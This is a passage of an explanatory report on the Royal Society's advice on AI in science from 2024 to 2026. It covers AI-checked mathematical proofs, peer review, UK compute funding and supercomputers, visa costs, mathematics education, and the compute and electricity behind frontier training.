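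The rewards in this study are large enough to create the pressure that Noble's group described, but the study does not show that AI caused them. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is also small, and some of it could be sensible if the data-rich questions are the ones researchers can now answer. The figures support the claim that scientists are rewarded for being good at AI, but Hao and colleagues did not measure rigour, so the study does not show whether those scientists do worse science.

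### Smith on hypotheses and peer review

Smith said more about scientific method in September 2025, when he gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee. He described, in what he called a slight parody, a scientist of the past who sat in an armchair, thought of a hypothesis, collected 30 pieces of data and saw whether they fitted. Now, he said, in fields from cosmology to genetics, "the data is there to give you the hypotheses". He said this "inverts" the way scientists might work and speeds up drug discovery.

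The coin-toss example shows the danger of this inversion. The old scientist tested one idea on 30 pieces of data, whereas the careless researcher tested 10,000 ideas on 40 patients and kept the one that happened to fit best. Researchers who draw a hypothesis from data need to test it on different data. Large collections such as UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records of about half a million people, greatly reduce the risk of chance matches. With 500,000 patients, the best of the 10,000 measurements would match only about 50.3 per cent of them, too close to the 50 per cent expected by chance to be mistaken for a discovery.

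But more data does not correct a skewed sample. At the June forum, Xiaoxuan Liu, a clinician scientist in Birmingham, reported that fewer than 5 per cent of skin cancer datasets recorded skin colour. Researchers who train a model on datasets without this information cannot tell from the data whether the model works equally well on dark and light skin.

Smith also asked how a black box fits with science's "canons of reproducibility, openness and understanding". He thought nobody much minds that a chess program cannot explain its moves, but people might worry about a surgical machine that could not explain itself. He wondered whether medicine needed a committee on the safety of algorithms, like the ones it has had for drugs, and called this a matter for a much wider debate.

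He was more relaxed about using AI for paperwork. He told the Lords that peer review was "almost breaking down" because too few academics would do it unpaid, and a 300-page paper in pure mathematics could take a reviewer a year. He saw considerable potential for AI to sort submissions, though he admitted that science would have to try it and see. He also said "bring it on" to the idea of a brilliant academic giving a chatbot a few sentences and getting back a grant application. That would save applicants time, but it would probably also lead to more applications, adding to the burden on reviewers.

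The Society has a policy on the use of generative AI in applying for its grants and assessing applications. Its later *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* extends this to the Society's own work. The Society encourages staff to use AI, especially to free them from onerous tasks, and promises to disclose where and how they use it. People remain responsible for the "most critical" scientific judgements and decisions, but the statement does not rule out AI making less critical ones.

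The statement also requires AI outputs to be "validated, reviewed and reproducible". Outputs are hard to reproduce exactly, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and its maker can withdraw the model. Staff can at least record what they asked and check the answer against other sources.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs written by AI in 2026 tested how much it matters that the models are black boxes. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was entered into Lean, a program that checks proofs, the day after the models found it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs that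 VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic and then OpenAI released these proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. It doesn't matter whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, or how they arrived at the idea. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, but they don't need to trust the model or understand how it works. The black-box objection therefore fails for the correctness of a proof, and Stodden's preference for verification over explanation looks right. If a 300-page proof were submitted in this form, Smith's reviewer would no longer have to spend a year finding out whether it was correct.

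The results also made some of what speakers had said at the Society out of date. At the June forum, the philosopher Shannon Vallor had said that generative AI could not produce anything truly novel. In an essay of early 2026, Noble had predicted that for the foreseeable future scientists would mostly see assistive tools, each adapted to one field. In mathematics, AI was soon solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

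Most sciences have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A proof checker could confirm every calculation in the coin-toss example, including the 97 per cent, without revealing that the measurements are useless for new patients. Whether a finding about patients or the climate is true depends on how researchers collected the data and whether others get the same result. For these subjects, the group's case for open data and code is as strong as it was in 2024.

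Even in mathematics, an author can write a correct proof without understanding it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

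The committee said the two previous meetings had drawn about 800 submissions. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 entries in November 2026, so the per-author cap had not kept the total down. The video is a modest test because an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation. A few live questions would reveal more. Noble had warned in her essay that scientists risk "losing the habit of thinking", but she relied on a correlation between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking, which could also occur if people who think less critically use AI more.

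## Advice to government on compute, data and talent, 2024 to 2026

When Noble's group asked for better access to computing power, or compute, in May 2024, the government already had a plan for it. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Fellow and a vice-president of research at Google, had chaired the government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). His panel found that the UK had only 1.3 per cent of the world's compute and none of the 25 most powerful machines. It wanted an AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, by the summer of 2023. By 2026 it wanted a full exascale machine, one that can do at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. The government promised £900 million when the review came out, according to *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

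The AI Research Resource went ahead with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew the £800 million its predecessor had promised for an exascale machine in Edinburgh, and the two sides argued at length about whether anyone had ever set the money aside. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, wrote that September that the project was "paused, not cancelled".

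In January 2025 ministers promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, puts the cost at £1 billion. In June, DSIT's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer* (2025) confirmed £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gave the details in July. The machine was to start work in early 2027 and would have ranked among the top five in the world at the time of the announcement, but the government no longer called it exascale. techUK welcomed the roadmap's direction but complained that it lacked detail.

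The Edinburgh supercomputer is already about a year late. EPCC (2026), the university centre that will run it, reported that procurement opened in July 2026 and that it expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, more than 12 months before the replacement arrives. The building is on schedule, and EPCC announced in September that its frame was complete (*AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). UKRI is also paying for four smaller computing resources around the country, including a £19.5 million expansion of Edinburgh's Cirrus machine, according to the University of Edinburgh's *'Step-change' for UK's digital horsepower*.

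The AI Research Resource has done better. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities used the machines for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The two-fifths figure reflects the opinions of people who received the computing time, and London Economics worked for the government that paid for it. The UK's machines are also slipping down the world ranking as other countries build. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

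### The Society's three submissions

The Royal Society put its requests to the Treasury three times in about a year. In the first, its *Budget 2024 / Spending Review submission* (2024), it asked for incentives for funders, companies and research institutions to share their computers and data. It suggested sponsored time on supercomputers and regional hubs, "akin to a CERN for AI".

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. The comparison is loose because CERN is one large site, while the Society had regional hubs in mind. A collider also stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, so an AI laboratory's members would have to keep paying for new ones. The Society did not say which countries would join, what the hubs would cost or who would decide which projects to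 run.

Sharing also helps only if somebody has spare capacity. The UK government's roadmap described public research computers as "routinely oversubscribed", and giving one scientist time on a full machine takes it from another. The argument for sharing is stronger for company machines, and for researchers in fields that have never had their own computers. The consultancy Technopolis, whose work Salmon also describes, found that references to AI in research had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent in five years, though probably from a low starting point.

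In its October 2024 submission, the Society asked for better guidance for researchers on data protection law and a national strategy on privacy enhancing technologies, which Noble's group had recommended in 2023. It also warned ministers not to let a forthcoming data bill endanger the EU's decision to allow personal data to flow to the UK.

In early 2025 the Society repeated most of this in its *Comprehensive Spending Review phase two*. It welcomed the twentyfold expansion and made one new request, that the government's investment in AI infrastructure follow good environmental practice, including measuring and reporting environmental impacts. It now wanted the guidance on data protection to be "scenario-specific", so that researchers could see which of the law's exemptions for science applied to work like theirs.

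Most of these points were missing from the Royal Society's *Submission to Autumn 2025 Budget* (2025), which asked for investment in AI infrastructure, skills and open science. The full text also called for deterring companies from building closed ecosystems for AI in science, but it did not mention a CERN for AI, environmental reporting or a privacy strategy. The Society did not explain these omissions. They need not mean a change of mind, since a budget submission has to be selective, but officials had little reason to treat a request as urgent when it disappeared within months.

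### Visas and fellowships

The Society was more persistent about talent. It asked for lower upfront visa costs in all three submissions, and Smith told the Fellows in 2024 that a Global Talent Visa cost almost £6,000 per applicant, which he called a "punitive tax on talent". The Society had commissioned an analysis from the immigration law firm Fragomen, which found that UK costs had risen by 58 per cent in three years and were on average 17 times those of other leading science nations.

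Most of the £6,000 is the health surcharge, which migrants pay in advance for every year of the visa to use the National Health Service. Researchers who move to other countries may pay for health insurance later, through their wages or privately. A comparison of upfront costs leaves this out, so the true difference is probably smaller than 17 to one. The upfront sum still matters to young scientists with families, because each dependant pays too, and to charities that cover it for their staff. Cancer Research UK's institutes spent more than £470,000 on visas in 2022/23.

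In September 2025 Smith told the Lords Science and Technology Committee that the system was "insane". He said DSIT wanted global talent while the Home Office tried to deter it. He saw an opportunity because some senior scientists wanted to leave the United States and young scientists from other countries no longer wanted to go there. The national academies had jointly proposed fellowships to attract them. Smith said "we got the Government to put up £54 million" and that the Society was adding about £30 million.

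Lord Stern objected that the universities these people would join also needed money. Smith replied that the money would go to those universities. But fellowships would not fix the universities' finances. According to the Society's autumn submission, universities recovered only 68.1 per cent of the full cost of their research in 2022/23, and their research deficit exceeded £6 billion the following year. The £84 million for fellowships is about 1.4 per cent of that deficit.

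### Mathematics to 18

Smith had reviewed mathematics teaching after 16 for the government in 2017, and no subject took up more of his speeches. In its 2024 report, Mathematical Futures, the Society proposed that pupils learn mathematics together with statistics, data and computing from the early years onwards, and use them in other subjects. All pupils would continue with some form of mathematics to 18.

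The Royal Society supported the plan with figures on the current system. About a third of pupils effectively fail mathematics at 16 each year, and few improve when they retake the exam. Almost half of working adults in England have the numeracy expected of an 11-year-old. Only 11 per cent of UK pupils reach the higher levels of the international PISA tests, against 41 per cent in Singapore.

Finding the teachers would be hard. In 2023/24 the government met only 63 per cent of its recruitment target for mathematics teachers and 36 per cent for computing teachers. Smith admitted to the Lords that the supply would never catch up, because the number of better-paid jobs for mathematicians is growing faster. He suggested that biology and psychology graduates, who have studied statistics, could teach much of the new material within their own subjects. This is plausible for data analysis but would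 do little for the teaching of algebra, which pupils also need.

The Society wanted two or three years of planning and trials, followed by 10 to 15 years of implementation. Nobody can say which technical jobs AI will have replaced by then. Smith also argued that citizens have to judge claims about risk and probability whatever their work, which is a better reason for the reform.

Rishi Sunak's policy of mathematics to 18 ended with the change of government. Smith (2025), in *Anniversary Day Address 2025*, said the commitment seemed to have been "consigned to the history books". He had hoped Labour's curriculum review would be radical, and called the result a lost opportunity. About 150,000 A-level students a year still leave school with little or no mathematics after 16.

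### What Britain should own

Smith gave his most general advice on AI policy in the same Lords session. He said Britain has no Google or Microsoft and should decide what it can own and be great at, what it is good at but must share with others, and what it can only buy or rent. He did not see the government doing this systematically.

The UK government had made a start two months earlier, when its roadmap defined sovereignty in computing as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", with machines on British soil. The roadmap said explicitly that this did not mean self-sufficiency. Keeping machines in Britain gives the government only partial control, however. Isambard-AI runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, which a British government cannot replace if the supply stops. Ownership is complicated in research too. The Society's autumn submission presented DeepMind's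 AlphaFold as a British success, although Google has owned DeepMind since 2014.

Smith criticised the Turing Institute's tie to a single research council and said more broadly that "UKRI never properly owned AI strategically". As the institute's former director he was not neutral, but his criticism is consistent with the Future of Compute review, which had found public computing fragmented and without a long-term plan. He did not want UKRI reorganised again. Under the roadmap, two bodies inside DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, received guaranteed shares of the AI Research Resource, so the ministry is now responsible for part of the strategy.

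He was less definite on regulation. He wanted officials to examine rules one by one and ask whether each still served its purpose or merely held back innovation. He gave the example of agriculture, where fears about altering human genes may have led to rules that restrict work on crops. He named no AI rule that he would repeal or introduce. When the committee asked what it should investigate next, he put education first. He called AI "amorphous and huge", but suggested looking at the balance between regulation and innovation.

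### Exascale machines and frontier AI

Smith told the Lords that frontier AI research needs "vast exascale computing and armies of PhD students", which is a reason Britain might have to rent. Whether he is right depends partly on what exascale means. The world supercomputer ranking measures calculations with 64-bit numbers, accurate to about 16 digits. By that measure Isambard-AI reaches only about 0.2 exaflops (0.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). But neural networks work well with much less precise 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process far faster. The 21 "AI exaflops" that the government claims for the AI Research Resource match Nvidia's peak figure for 8-bit numbers, which includes a shortcut for skipping zeros that training seldom uses.

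A more realistic estimate starts from Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the peak is about 5.4 × 10¹⁸. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another. If the machine achieves 37 per cent of its peak, a fairly typical share, it sustains 2 × 10¹⁸. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

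The peak doubles with 8-bit numbers, and the run takes between nine and ten months at the same utilisation. Both figures are for a machine that never breaks down and has no other users.

A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need three to six times as much computing power. A machine that sustained 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than three years for a run of this size, so Smith's "exascale" is too modest. If the government counts its 2030 target of 420 AI exaflops in the same way as today's 21, the expanded resource could do the run in two to four weeks. But the resource will consist of several machines and rented cloud servers, which cannot easily train one model together.

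But a frontier model may not need 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Isambard-AI could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in one to two months.

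This does not mean Bristol could have built Claude. Kaplan gave an upper limit, and many of the models may have come close to it. A company also uses computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and keeps many of those algorithms secret. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Smith was therefore right that Britain cannot cheaply compete with the leading companies, but scientists can study, test and adapt existing models on much smaller machines.

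### Electricity and cooling water

Smith told the Lords that there would not be enough electricity or cooling water to keep expanding data centres, so the growth "will come to a natural end", though he gave no date. He presented this as the limit on what people feared from general AI and ever bigger computers.

The expansion of AI computing showed little sign of ending by late 2026. The new computer room in Edinburgh will supply its supercomputer with 24 megawatts, about as much as 14 Edinburgh Airports use. According to the government's compute roadmap, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries are building AI campuses of more than 1,000 megawatts each, over 40 times Edinburgh's supply. The government expects the UK to need at least 6,000 megawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its present data-centre capacity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*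 (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman wrote that American AI construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history.

Forecasts of demand also support Smith. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimated that AI users currently need 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load, so 1.1 trillion hours would use 770 terawatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling. That is more than twice what the UK uses in a year. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and some of the computing can happen abroad, but this much demand could not be met in Britain with today's technology.

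The public supercomputer Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million chip-hours a year if it runs day and night, which is around 0.1 per cent of Technopolis's estimate of current demand.

Even if a shortage of electricity stops the growth in scale, AI may still become more capable. If better algorithms halve the number of operations a task requires, the same power station can support twice as much of it. Judging by Kaplan's account, such improvements have recently mattered more than larger training runs. People who fear advanced AI therefore cannot rely on a shortage of electricity to prevent it.

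### Outcomes by December 2026

Smith did not mention AI in his last Anniversary Address, on 1 December 2025. It had been one of his three themes a year earlier, and it took up one of the three parts of the Society's autumn submission. He spoke instead about research funding, schools, visas and political attacks on science, especially in the United States. The closest he came to AI was misinformation, which a working group was studying, as he had told the Lords in September, as part of Science 2040, the Society's programme on the future of British science. Since he left, Noble has continued the Society's argument about AI in research in a 2026 essay on peer review and opaque models.

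Ministers acted on computing more than on anything else the Society had asked for, but they had their own reasons, and the roadmap does not mention the Society. More money may follow. According to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian news report, the government's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 included a new £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, the same sum it had promised Edinburgh a year earlier.

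| The Society's request | Latest position, up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More public computing power for AI | The government published its Compute Roadmap in July 2025, with up to £2 billion and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. |
| Stronger national supercomputing (the Society did not specify an exascale machine) | The government halted the exascale project in 2024 and funded another Edinburgh machine in 2025. EPCC expects it to enter service in early 2028. |
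| Shared facilities and regional hubs, "akin to a CERN for AI" | EPCC became the first of several planned National Supercomputing Centres. They are British centres, without CERN's joint international funding. |
| Reporting of AI's environmental impact | The government promised "clear sustainability metrics" for new machines in the AI Research Resource. |
| AI tools, skills and open science for researchers | DSIT published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025. The Society had welcomed the plan for one and offered to help. |
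| Lower upfront visa costs | In December 2025 Smith said that UK visas were still among the most expensive in the world. |
| Mathematics and data education to 18 | Labour did not keep Sunak's commitment, and Smith judged its curriculum review "not at all ambitious". |
| Data protection guidance and a national strategy on privacy enhancing technologies | The Society asked for both in October 2024 and early 2025, but for neither in its autumn 2025 submission. |
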